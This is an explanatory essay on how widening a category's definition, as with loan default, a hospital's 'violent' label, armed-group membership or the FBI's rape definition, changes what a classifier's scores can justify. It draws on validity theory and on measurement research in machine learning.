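# What a classifier's output means after the definition of its category is widened

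## What a classifier predicts and who decides what counts

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out patients who may have sepsis, social media companies use them to find hateful posts, armed forces have used them to estimate whether a person belongs to an armed group, and banks have used them for decades to help decide who gets a loan. Whoever is in charge of a category's definition can change it. A legislature can reduce how late a borrower must be to count as a defaulter, and a medical panel can loosen the criteria for a diagnosis. The label usually stays the same, so its reader may not know that it now covers different cases.

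Most classifiers are built by supervised learning. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand (2006) describes the task as using cases whose true class is already known to build a rule that can classify new cases from measurements alone. The "supervisor" is whoever supplied the known classes.

### Scores, flags and grades

A lender might have records of 1,000 past loans. The inputs, or *features*, are facts from each loan's application form, such as income, existing debts and years at the same address. The lender has also given each loan a *label* based on how it turned out, marking 100 "bad" and the rest "good". In *training*, an algorithm adjusts a formula until it reproduces the labels from the features as closely as it can. The formula then gives each new applicant a *score*, here a number between 0 and 1 that the lender reads as the probability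 of a bad loan. To act on the scores, the lender picks a *threshold*, say 0.20, and gives every applicant at or above it a *flag*.

The share of bad loans among all loans, 10% in this example, is the *base rate*, which medical writers call prevalence. Suppose the lender tries the formula on another 1,000 loans with the same base rate, so 100 are bad. The formula flags 150 loans, and 60 of those turn out bad. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are positive, 60 out of 150, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of positive cases that the formula flags, 60 out of 100, or 60%. A lower threshold would catch more bad loans but also turn away more people who would have repaid.

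The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a woman with cancer needed. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

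The scores themselves can be graded in two further ways before anyone sets a threshold. A classifier has good *calibration* if its probabilities match what happens. Among applicants who score about 0.20, for example, about 20 in 100 should fail to repay. Ranking quality is measured separately, usually by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad loan has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, but would put a woman almost certain to have cancer far below any sensible threshold.

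None of these measures tests whether the labels are correct. A lender who marked the wrong loans "bad" could still get a high AUC and excellent calibration, because the scores would be compared with those same wrong labels.

### Construct, target definition and label

The lender wants to know something like creditworthiness, meaning whether this person can and will repay. Financial records don't show this directly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) borrows a distinction from measurement theory between a *construct*, the attribute one wants to measure, and the procedure that turns it into something recordable. The procedure has two parts that are easy to confuse. The *target definition* is the rule used to decide which cases count as members of the category, and the *label* is the yes or no that a particular case receives when someone or something applies that rule.

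Lenders usually define the target category by a number of months. According to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019), banks commonly put the point of default at three payments, or 90 days, in arrears long before international capital rules partly standardised it. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule as three missed payments in a twelve-month cycle and notes that the bank's own modelling team sets it. *Credit Scores* (2024) says that conventional American scores predict whether a consumer will fall 90 days or more behind on any debt within the next eight quarters, which happened to 18.4% of the consumers in its sample. These similar rules pick out different people. For example, a borrower who skips a payment in January, May and September, and catches up each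 time, has missed three payments in a year without ever being 90 days late.

Hand quotes a far more elaborate definition for credit cards. A "good" account must be at least ten months old, with activity in six of the latest ten months, purchases above $50 in at least three of the past 24 months, and no more than one 30-day delinquency in those 24 months. An account is "bad" if it has been 90 days delinquent with at least $50 outstanding, if it has been 60 days delinquent three times in a year with at least $50 outstanding, or if its holder went bankrupt. Some accounts are neither, such as a card opened eight months ago and always paid on time.

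A definition can include cases that fall outside the construct and exclude cases that fall within it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, remarks that some late payers have no financial difficulties and pay late out of habit. A 90-day rule correctly labels such a person a defaulter, but the label is a poor guide to their means. Someone else may keep up every instalment by borrowing elsewhere on ruinous terms, and the same rule labels that person "good". A label can also be wrong under its own definition, as when a clerk posts a payment to the wrong account. The gap between label and definition tends to be wider when people do the labelling, because they have to use judgement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every human label as a product of both the property in question and the annotator's thinking, context and social surroundings.

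Closing these gaps can take a lot of work. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with fifteen data scientists, describes one who needed a rule for deciding from veterinary records which animals had a given disease. Vets could recognise a diabetic dog but could not state the rule. The data scientist drafted one, the vet read the clinical notes and picked out animals it had misclassified, and the data scientist added a condition, for instance on white blood cell count. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and stopped with about a tenth of cases still mislabelled, which the data scientist judged acceptable. Each round changed the definition but not the construct, which is what a vet means by the disease.

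A definition should be revised to fit the construct it is meant to capture. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) draws on metrology, the science of measurement, where practitioners ask whether an instrument is designed to measure the quantity its users care about and whether it in fact measures what it is designed to measure. A classifier's accuracy against its labels bears mostly on the second question. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

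### Another number would do

The 90-day limit for counting an overdue debt as a default is a convention. Article 178 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation treats a borrower as in default when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely without steps such as seizing collateral, or when a material debt is more than 90 days overdue. The article also let national supervisors use 180 days instead for certain loans, mainly those secured on property, but the EU has since withdrawn that option.

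The EBA's *Report on the Use of the 180 Days Past Due Criterion* (2017) shows how the choice between 90 and 180 days affects what counts as default. The regulator asked the few banks still using 180 days, most of them British, what would happen if they moved to 90. On average, 1.16% of the money lent under the 180-day rule was already in default, and another 0.23% was between 90 and 180 days past due. Loans in default under both rules are the *core cases*, and those in default only under the 90-day rule are the *added cases*. The move would increase the value of loans classed as in default by about a fifth, with no change in what borrowers had done.

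Under the wider definition of default, the banks' estimates of the probability of default for loans not yet in default were forecast to rise by 43.52% on average, with increases ranging from zero to 116.07%. The EBA regarded the overall effect as an upper bound, partly because habitual late payers would probably start paying on time once lateness had consequences. The estimated share of a loan that a bank loses after a default was forecast to fall by 9.58% on average for the same loans. The EBA had expected a fall because many of the added cases would recover without loss.

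### Hand's argument about arbitrary classes

In a 2006 article, Hand asked whether decades of new classification methods had brought the practical gains reported for them. Part of the article concerns definitions like these. Hand contrasts being three months in arrears, which is a cutoff on a continuous scale, with having or not having a tumour. People choose such cutoffs and may later decide that others would have been better. For example, four months might suit a lender better if the economy changed. Hand concluded that if the definition can change between building a classifier and using it, there is little sense in tuning the classifier very finely to the original definition.

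To support this argument, Hand took ten randomly selected data sets and compared the best error rate in the literature with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes with a straight boundary. The old method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. The extra accuracy of newer methods therefore comes from finer detail in the data, which a change of definition can easily make irrelevant. Hand did not claim that simple models must do better after such a change, since that depends on how the two definitions differ.

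Jerome Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because in more than half of the data sets the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one. Friedman agreed that most modern methods ignored the problem of changing definitions, but thought that modellers often cause it themselves. Days in arrears are a number, for example, so a modeller can predict that number instead of a category. If the task requires a yes or no, Friedman advised keeping the raw data and retraining when the definition changes. A modeller who suspects a problem but doesn't know what kind can also regularize more heavily, to keep the formula from fitting its training data too closely. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted heavier regularization as a remedy, but saw no reason to expect the regularized modern method to beat the simple old one if nobody can tell how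 much regularization is needed.

Friedman's advice is good for lenders if they have kept the underlying figures, which Hand says they often have not. It is much harder to follow for labels such as "hateful" or "member of an armed group", because they have no underlying figures to which a new threshold could be applied. When the definition of such a label changes, someone generally has to re-examine the cases.

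Ross Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, reports in *Comment* that the oldest data behind a model are commonly three years old when it goes into service, and that models are then commonly used for three more years and occasionally for more than five. A definition would have to stay the same for about six years for the earliest labels and the latest decisions to rest on the same rule. Gayler adds that credit scorers protect themselves by preferring models that change little when a somewhat arbitrary choice changes a little. This is a sensible precaution against a change from three months to four, but an authority that redefines a category may make much larger changes.

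### Who sets the definition

Some categories have official definitions, as default does in banking law, while others are defined by whoever builds the model. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) uses the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" employees. What makes an employee good is not self-evident, so someone must define it in terms of something measurable. The reasons for choosing a definition can have little to do with the concept it is meant to capture. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed set out to predict "health complications" of diabetes using a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function that was more closely related to the available blood markers. The project demonstrated a method and was not a clinical tool, so little harm followed, but the switch changed what "health complications"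 meant. Another interviewee used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. The interviewees were generally stricter about predictive performance than about validity, which no single number measures.

The people who write the rule for what counts in a category are seldom the ones who apply it to cases or read the classifier's scores, though the arrangement varies by field.

| Word on the screen | Construct | Who typically sets the target definition | Who or what applies it |
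|---|---|---|---|
| In default | Inability or unwillingness to repay | Legislators, bank supervisors, a bank's modelling team | Accounting software, loan officers |
| Septic | A dangerous bodily response to infection | Panels of medical specialists | Clinicians, or a program run over patient records |
| Hateful | Hostility towards a protected group | A platform's policy staff | Annotation teams following written guidelines |
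| Member of an armed group | Belonging to, or fighting for, the group | Commanders, governments | Intelligence analysts |

Annotation teams appear in the last column but often belong in the third as well. When guidelines leave a hard case open and annotators habitually decide it one way, that decision becomes part of the rule used in practice, whether or not anyone writes it down.

A *redefinition* is a deliberate change to the target definition, and it can narrow or widen a category. Widening keeps the core cases and adds others under the same word, even if no patient, post or borrower has changed. The classifier may keep using the formula it learned from the old labels, or its owners may retrain it on new ones. Suppose a loan officer, nurse, moderator or soldier then sees a score of 0.8. If the score comes from the old formula, what can they infer about membership in the category as now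 defined? If it comes from the retrained classifier, what can they still infer about the illness, hostility or danger that was the original reason for building a classifier?

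## The chain of claims between a score and its meaning

Whether a nurse or a soldier can still rely on a score of 0.8 after the category is redefined depends on the claims that connect the score to a decision. People who use classifiers seldom write these claims down. Psychologists have studied similar claims about test scores since the 1950s, because they cannot directly observe most of what they test for, such as anxiety or creativity.

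Suppose a psychiatric hospital has a classifier that scores newly admitted patients. The hospital trained it on past records, in which staff had marked a patient "violent" if the patient physically attacked someone within 30 days of admission. Its features come from the admission form and include age, diagnosis and any earlier assaults. When a score passes the threshold, the word "violent" appears beside the patient's name, and the hospital assigns a nurse to stay with that patient day and night. The hospital wants to know whether a patient is dangerous, meaning disposed to injure other people.

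To get from the flag to the nurse, the hospital has to accept four premises:

1. The score predicts the label. Patients with high scores are more likely than others to end up with "violent" in their records.
2. The label applies the target definition correctly. Staff marked the patients who physically attacked someone within 30 days, and nobody else.
3. The definition captures the construct. Patients who attack someone within 30 days are, by and large, the dangerous ones.
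4. The construct justifies the action. A dangerous patient should have a nurse in constant attendance.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. Staff may not bother to record a slap from a frail patient. A dangerous patient may be too heavily sedated to attack anyone in the first month. Constant observation may make some dangerous patients more hostile. Each premise also needs different evidence. The hospital can check the score's predictions against records it kept out of training. To check the labels, it needs the original incident notes. To find out whether the nurse helps, it has to compare similar patients with and without one.

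Michael Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, calls a chain like this an *interpretive argument*, meaning the inferences and assumptions that lead from a score to a conclusion or decision. He calls the separate case for believing it a *validity argument*. Kane wanted testers to write out the interpretive argument first, so that they would know what evidence to collect, and then to concentrate on its most doubtful assumptions. The American testing standards of the time gave little help in deciding where to concentrate. Of the 25 standards in their chapter on validity, 16 dealt with comparing scores with some outcome and only three with constructs.

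### Evidence about something nobody can observe

The claim that the definition captures dangerousness is the hardest to test, since nobody can look up how dangerous a patient is. A committee of the American Psychological Association faced the same difficulty with personality tests in the early 1950s and introduced the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then set out the theory in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which applies whenever investigators accept no available outcome as an adequate definition of the quality they want to measure.

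"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes an imaginary test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The claim that scores are correlated with sweating needs no further interpretation. But someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. They can do this by working out what else should be true under each explanation and checking it. Scores on the imaginary test also rise with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55) and with scores on an established anxiety scale (0.68). They have almost no relationship to social class or career aims, which is evidence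 against the ambition explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observable facts its *nomological network*. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so psychologists who know few of the laws about anxiety have only a vague idea of what anxiety is. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the study. The hospital's network might include the prediction that dangerous patients injure more people after discharge. If patients who attacked someone in their first 30 days later injure no more people than other patients do, the hospital has to doubt either its definition or its theory of dangerousness.

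Evidence can settle a dispute about what a test measures only if both sides accept roughly the same network of claims about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people, A and B, who define "aggressiveness" differently. A means open assault, while B includes repressed hostility. A study that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl add that anyone who changes the network to fit unexpected results is in effect redefining the construct, and should collect new data before publishing the new interpretation.

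Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a measure can fail to capture its construct. In *construct underrepresentation*, the measure leaves out important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the construct affects the scores, as when poor readers do badly on a test of subject knowledge because its language is difficult. Messick counts any summary of consistent behaviour as a score, so both terms apply to records of attacks as well as exam results. The hospital's 30-day rule underrepresents dangerousness because it leaves out the sedated patient. It also has construct-irrelevant variance if patients on crowded wards lash out more than equally dangerous patients on quiet ones.

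What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick observes that skill at communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct in the American mathematics teachers' standards. Broadening a construct can therefore turn what was an error in the scores into part of what they should reflect.

### What a wider definition does to the premises

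Now suppose the hospital widens its definition of "violent" to cover any patient who attacks or threatens someone within 30 days. Patients who attack are the core cases, and those who only threaten are the added cases. The hospital does not change the classifier, so each patient gets the same score they would have got under the old definition.

A nurse who knows the old definition can still read a flag as a sign that the patient is fairly likely to attack someone. The announcement did not change the evidence for that reading, and all four premises support it as well as before. A nurse who knows only the new definition will take the flag to mean "likely to attack or threaten someone", but the support for that reading fails at the first premise. The hospital has compared the scores with records of attacks but never with records of threats. Its old labels are also wrong under the new definition,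 because every patient who made threats without attacking anyone is labeled "no" when the new definition requires "yes", although the staff made no mistake.

The lack of evidence matters most for unflagged patients. The wider rule still counts everyone who attacks, so a flagged patient is at least as likely to be "violent" in the new sense as in the old. But an unflagged patient who is very unlikely to attack may still be very likely to make threats, which the wider rule also counts as violence.

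If the hospital relabels its records and retrains the classifier, it can test the predictions again and may well get good results. But it also has to recheck the labels, because deciding whether a remark was a threat takes more judgement than deciding whether a patient threw a punch. Such judgements can be wrong. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter.

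Even if every label were correct, the wider definition might not capture dangerousness. Any evidence linking attacks to later injuries came from patients who attacked, so it does not cover patients who only threaten. The new rule may capture dangerousness better than the old one because it can include a sedated patient who describes in detail what he will do to the night nurse. It may also do worse, if most threats come from frightened or confused people who never hurt anyone. In Messick's terms, widening a definition can reduce construct underrepresentation and add construct-irrelevant variance at the same time. The hospital can find out which effect is larger only by following up the added cases.

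The premise that a dangerous patient should have a nurse in attendance still holds, with or without retraining, because it does not depend on how "violent" is defined. But it is not enough to justify the decision if the hospital widened the definition because it now cares about something else, such as how safe its staff feel. Kane points out that a decision also rests on assumptions about the relative value of the possible outcomes. The hospital weighed the cost and intrusion of constant observation against broken bones. It would have to weigh them again against frightening remarks, and might conclude that a calm conversation is a better response than a nurse at the bedside.

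In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that justifying what a score means and justifying how people use it are different concerns that should not share the name "validity". Messick puts both under construct validity. With either terminology, separating claims about a score's meaning from claims about its use is helpful when a definition changes, because a hospital can be right about who is dangerous and wrong about what to do, or the reverse.

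### Can an announcement make a test less valid?

Messick locates validity in the meaning of the scores rather than in the test, so a new reading of old scores needs its own support. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) take the simpler view that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. By this standard, the announcement cannot change what the classifier measures. If differences in dangerousness affected the ward's scores before the announcement, they still do, and the classifier is as valid a measure of dangerousness as before.

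*The end of construct validity* defends a similar position with the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things released. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measures of phlogiston were valid in the seventeenth century and became invalid when the theory was refuted. The paper rejects this conclusion as absurd. It argues that validity is a property of the instrument, so measures of phlogiston were never valid, because no instrument ever measured it.

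Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that the two accounts complement each other. When a category is redefined, both imply that the old interpretation of the score stands if it was sound, and that the new one needs its own support. They differ more over classifiers whose categories have not been redefined. A dangerous disposition may cause a history of assaults, but it does not cause a patient's age. To the extent that the ward's score depends on age, it can predict attacks very well without measuring dangerousness in the causal sense.

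### Validity in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers adopted this vocabulary when they began to trace the failures of AI systems to badly chosen targets. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) reviewed the components of construct validity in detail and related them to measures of algorithmic fairness. Amanda Coston and colleagues (2023) applied several kinds of validity to algorithms that guide decisions. Guerdan and colleagues' summary of these kinds includes internal validity (whether a defensible causal relationship connects the features to the target) and external validity (whether a model performs as well in use as it did in testing). If the psychiatric hospital lent its classifier to a hospital with much younger patients, external validity would be in doubt even if both hospitals defined violence in the same way. Redefining violence for the same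 patients puts construct validity in doubt.

Guerdan and colleagues also discuss Mussgnug's argument that data scientists avoid questions of validity by describing measurement as prediction. Researchers who estimate poverty from satellite images, for example, often say that they are "predicting poverty", although the poverty already exists and they are trying to measure it. Strictly, they are predicting the value that an existing measure of poverty would give. They can report how closely their predictions match that measure without asking whether it is a good one.

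Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare between September and December 2023 to find out how practitioners choose their targets. In interviews of about an hour, each data scientist first discussed a past project, including any doubts about what it predicted. The interviewer then gave them an imaginary task of choosing an outcome that would identify patients with high future "medical acuity" or students who were "academically at risk". After they answered, the interviewer showed them how well models could predict each possible outcome and asked again.

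According to measurement theory, researchers should define a construct and design a measure before collecting data. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, weighing validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and how easily the model could transfer to another site. Some borrowed a target from an earlier project or combined several outcomes into one. Others swapped one outcome for another, used an outcome that was easy to collect in place of a scarce one, or refined a rule case by case. All of these can change the target definition, so redefinition is a normal part of building a classifier and usually happens before anyone relies on the scores.

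Guerdan and colleagues accept that many of these projects were really measurement, but they found more concern for validity than Mussgnug's argument suggests. One data scientist defined students' "academic work ethic" as the gap between their school grades and the grades predicted by their test scores. While teaching first-year students, the data scientist noticed that those with a low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The predictions also matched who stayed at college and graduated. This is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for, although the data scientist collected some of it by chance. Another interviewee described construct-irrelevant variance without using the term, objecting to time spent in hospital as a measure of how sick patients are because staffing and crowding also affect the length of a stay.

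A third interviewee had a model that accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease, and planned to use it on everyone who visited a general clinic. The model had learned only from patients whom doctors had tested, and those patients already looked ill. Its accuracy figures had not revealed this problem. The interviewee could find no workable remedy and abandoned the project.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend that teams set a minimum standard for validity and the other criteria before they start adjusting the target. Otherwise teams may lower the standard a little with each adjustment, as happened in several of the projects. The study can't show how common this is because the interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, most had years of experience, and the researchers didn't interview the clinicians and teachers who worked with them.

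*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes "measurement by renaming", a habit in computational social science. Researchers use software to turn documents into lists of numbers, calculate the distance between two lists, and call the result "novelty", though it may reflect only a change of vocabulary. A hospital that widens its definition of "violent" but keeps its old scores is also giving an existing number a new name. Psychology has a similar problem. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists test their constructs the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

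### Is accurate prediction enough?

A practical person may think that none of this matters as long as the classifier predicts well. The psychologist J. P. Guilford expressed this view in 1946, when he wrote that, broadly speaking, a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*). Anne Anastasi, quoted by Cronbach and Meehl, called it pure speculation to claim that a test measures anything beyond the specific outcome used to check it. The hospital could similarly argue that attacks are easy to count while dangerousness is obscure. It could ask what a theory of dangerousness adds if the classifier finds the patients who will attack and a nurse prevents the attacks.

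This is a good argument under the old definition, because an attack is a harm in itself and the hospital wants to prevent it whatever disposition led to it. The argument is much weaker under the new definition, because the label now covers both attacks and threats, and an accurate prediction of the label does not show which to expect.

Accuracy is always measured against a particular label. After the redefinition, the hospital can calculate one figure for attacks and another for attacks or threats, but neither figure shows which label it ought to use. Choosing the label with the higher figure would be a mistake, because the hospital could get perfect accuracy by defining a "violent" patient as one with an earlier assault on the admission form, a fact the classifier already has as a feature. Everyone would reject this definition, and the reason would have to be that it fails to pick out the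 patients the hospital is worried about. The data scientist who switched from heart disease to kidney function had a milder form of this problem. The blood markers used as features were so closely related to the definition of the new outcome that it was unclear whether the model had found a real predictive signal.

A change of definition also creates difficulties for someone who relies on prediction alone. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a proposal to do without constructs and simply list what each test predicts. To save labour, its supporters would count evidence about an old measure as evidence about a new one if the new measure predicted the old. Cronbach and Meehl reply that this is safe only if nearly everything reliable in each measure is also in the other. Records of attacks will agree that closely with records of attacks or threats only if threats without attacks are rare. Otherwise, those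 who rely on prediction alone have to collect evidence again. With a well-supported theory of dangerousness, they could at least make an informed guess about which threats are serious and decide which of the added cases to study first. Cronbach and Meehl see this as the practical use of constructs, because counsellors often have to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has measured a correlation.

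Prediction is enough when the recorded outcome is itself what people care about. Messick accepts that reading skill is no longer a contaminant when a test is meant only to predict performance in a job that requires reading. Suppose an office in the hospital has to process a form for every patient whom staff record as violent, and its manager wants to know how many forms to expect next month. The manager doesn't need to know whether threats are a sign of dangerousness. When the definition widens, the office can retrain the classifier on the new labels, check it against recent records and keep using it. Even labelling mistakes do no harm here, because a form filled in by mistake takes just as long to process.

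## When a broader definition names a different thing

Unlike the manager who forecasts paperwork, the nurse at the bedside needs to know what "violent" means. A wider definition may measure dangerousness better, or it may combine different things under the old name. Which is more likely depends partly on how the authority widened the definition.

### Four ways to widen a category

The simplest way to widen a definition is to lower a cut-off on a single scale. The EU did this when it withdrew the option of waiting 180 days before counting an overdue loan as a default, and medical panels have lowered the blood sugar level that counts as diabetes in pregnancy. The added cases have less of whatever the scale measures. This usually doesn't change the construct, but lower values on a scale can reflect something different from higher ones. For example, borrowers who have plenty of money but habitually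 pay late may well be among those 100 days overdue, but probably seldom among those 200 days overdue.

An authority can also *add a kind of case that the old rule wrongly left out*. Suppose the hospital used to record only attacks on staff as violence and now includes attacks on other patients. The added cases may be as serious as the core cases, but whether the old rule was wrong to leave them out depends on what the hospital wants to know. The change corrects the rule if the hospital wants to know who injures people, but if it wants to know who endangers its staff, the change replaces the category with a different one.

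Weakening the connection that membership requires is a bigger step. Imagine an army that defines members of an armed group as people who take orders from its commanders, and later includes anyone who pays the group's road tolls. A lorry driver who pays the toll, perhaps only to keep the lorry, has a different kind of relationship with the group, not a weaker version of a fighter's. Under the old definition, an analyst could infer from someone's membership that the person might attack on command, but paying a toll doesn't support that inference.

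Finally, an authority can *accept weaker evidence* of the same membership. The army might still require that members take orders, but accept one informant's word where it used to require two. The standard of proof is part of the rule the army applies, so this is also a redefinition, and it lengthens the list of members. But further investigation could show whether each added person is a real member whom the army used to miss or a mistake, whereas for the lorry driver it would only confirm the tolls.

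Real changes often both lower a cut-off and add a kind of case. *Temporal Changes in Effect Sizes of Studies Comparing Individuals With and Without Autism* (Rødgaard, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) lists possible reasons why the measured rate of autism rose from under 0.05% in 1966 to 1.47% of American eight-year-olds. Clinicians may now diagnose people with milder symptoms, which lowers a cut-off, and may be more willing to diagnose people with an IQ in the normal range, which adds a kind of case. Some researchers also use less stringent methods of finding cases, and their studies put the lifetime rate above 2%. Autism may also have become more common.

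### Concept creep

Categories can widen without anyone deciding to widen them. Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, argued that psychology's concepts of harm, such as abuse, trauma and prejudice, have expanded in two directions. *Vertical* creep extends a concept to less extreme cases, much like lowering a cut-off. *Horizontal* creep extends it to new kinds of case, whether or not leaving them out was a mistake.

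*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) uses bullying as an example. In the 1970s the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. It spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, to shunning and to messages online. It spread vertically to acts that are unintentional, happen once or target someone with equal or greater power. The two directions are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, a single insult to one's boss looks more like a different sort of event than a mild case of tormenting a smaller child.

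Word counts from about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 show that "addiction" became less closely associated with substances and more with behaviours such as gaming. The evidence on official diagnostic criteria is more mixed. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that pooled the results of studies in which the same people were diagnosed under successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. It found no general loosening between 1980 and 2013, although the criteria for some disorders, including autism, did widen.

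Written rules and everyday practice can move in opposite directions. *How has DSM-5 Affected Autism Diagnosis?* (2019) pooled 33 studies and found that the criteria published in 2013 reduce autism diagnoses by about 21%. Yet Swedish children aged 7 to 12 diagnosed in 2014 had symptom scores 50% lower than those diagnosed in 2004, according to a study that Rødgaard and colleagues cite, and autism became five times as common in that age group. A classifier trained on diagnoses learns from what clinicians do, even when that differs from the manual.

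People disagree about whether such widening is progress. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes a view popular on the political left, that societies are at last noticing harms they used to tolerate, and one popular on the right, that societies are becoming over-sensitive. *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* reports that the right has broad concepts too, for categories such as terrorism and sexual deviance. These differences matter for labels because they extend across topics. Haslam and colleagues report that people with a broad concept of bullying also tend to have broad concepts of trauma and prejudice, so a platform that replaces its annotators could widen several categories at once without editing its guidelines.

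### The FBI's revised definition of rape

For more than 80 years, the FBI defined rape in its national crime statistics as "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". Since January 2013, its definition has covered any penetration of the vagina or anus with a body part or object, and oral penetration by a sex organ, without the victim's consent. It includes male victims and offences without physical force, such as those in which the offender uses drugs or alcohol instead.

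Some police agencies already reported each incident in enough detail for the FBI to count the same year's offences both ways. The FBI's *Rape addendum* to its 2013 statistics gives the results:

| Offences reported in 2013 | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rape of women and girls | 26,994 | 26,994 |
| Rape of men and boys | – | 611 |
| Sodomy | – | 7,602 |
| Sexual assault with an object | – | 3,043 |
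| Total | 26,994 | 38,250 |

The 11,256 added cases increase the total by 41.7%. About a third of the 18,415 agencies in the FBI's programme reported in this form, and nobody had shown that they were a representative sample. The comparison also can't measure how many cases the FBI added by dropping the requirement of force, because the figure for women and girls is the same in both columns and comes from reports that already included victims who were unable to consent.

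Supporters of the new definition saw it as a correction. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, said it would provide "a more accurate understanding of the scope and volume of these crimes". Murtha (2014), writing for the Women's Law Project, called the new statistics a milestone in a long campaign to bring national data closer to reality. In Messick's terms, they thought the old rule underrepresented its construct, which they took to be sexual penetration without consent. On their view, a man who reported such an assault in 2012 was already a rape victim whom the statistics left out.

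### Can an authority get its own category wrong?

Not everyone would accept that the old count was inaccurate. One could argue that an official category is whatever the competent authority declares it to be:

1. A word means only what people make it mean.
2. For an official category, one authority has the right to settle the meaning.
3. A case belongs to the category if and only if it fits the meaning that the authority has settled.
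4. So the authority can't be mistaken about which cases belong, although its rule may be unwise and its clerks may misapply it.

The first premise is hard to deny. Cappelen (2018), a philosopher who studies how people assess and improve concepts, points out in *Conceptual Engineering* that we could use "marriage" to mean camel or soup. The second is plausible for law. In *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, McPherson and Plunkett (2021) suggest that perhaps only authorised legislators may make certain changes to legal terms. The argument works well for "in default" when a bank calculates the capital that regulators require, because default in that sense is a legal status.

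The argument works badly for Holder's remark. If rape, for statistical purposes, is just whatever fits the FBI's current rule, then 26,994 and 38,250 are both perfectly accurate, and neither can be more accurate than the other. A defender could reply that Holder was speaking loosely and meant that the new count was more useful. But to explain what it is more useful for, the defender would have to mention something the rule is meant to track, such as how many people suffer penetration without consent.

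The right to redefine a word also doesn't justify carrying over the evidence and associations it acquired under an earlier definition. Cappelen calls the influence of a word itself, apart from its meaning, a *lexical effect*. For example, some supporters of same-sex marriage would have rejected an invented word in place of "marriage", even if it carried exactly the same legal rights. If an army extends "member of an armed group" to people who pay tolls, soldiers may react to a lorry driver who has paid one with the alarm they learned to feel toward fighters. The army's authority over the definition doesn't justify that alarm.

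The opposing view is that a category answers to a construct:

1. People set up the category to keep track of an attribute that matters to them, such as dangerousness.
2. Announcing a new rule doesn't change who has the attribute.
3. So a rule can pick out the people who have it well or badly.
4. So an authority can get its category wrong, and a redefinition can make it worse.

This fits the hospital case well, but people may disagree about which attribute the category is meant to track, as Cronbach and Meehl's two disputants did about "aggressiveness". Cappelen imagines a god who knows the meaning of every word and tells us that "torture", as we use it, doesn't cover waterboarding. The public argument would probably continue, because people are arguing about what the word *should* cover. An authority's critics may likewise be proposing a different construct. If so, they haven't shown that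 the authority made a factual error.

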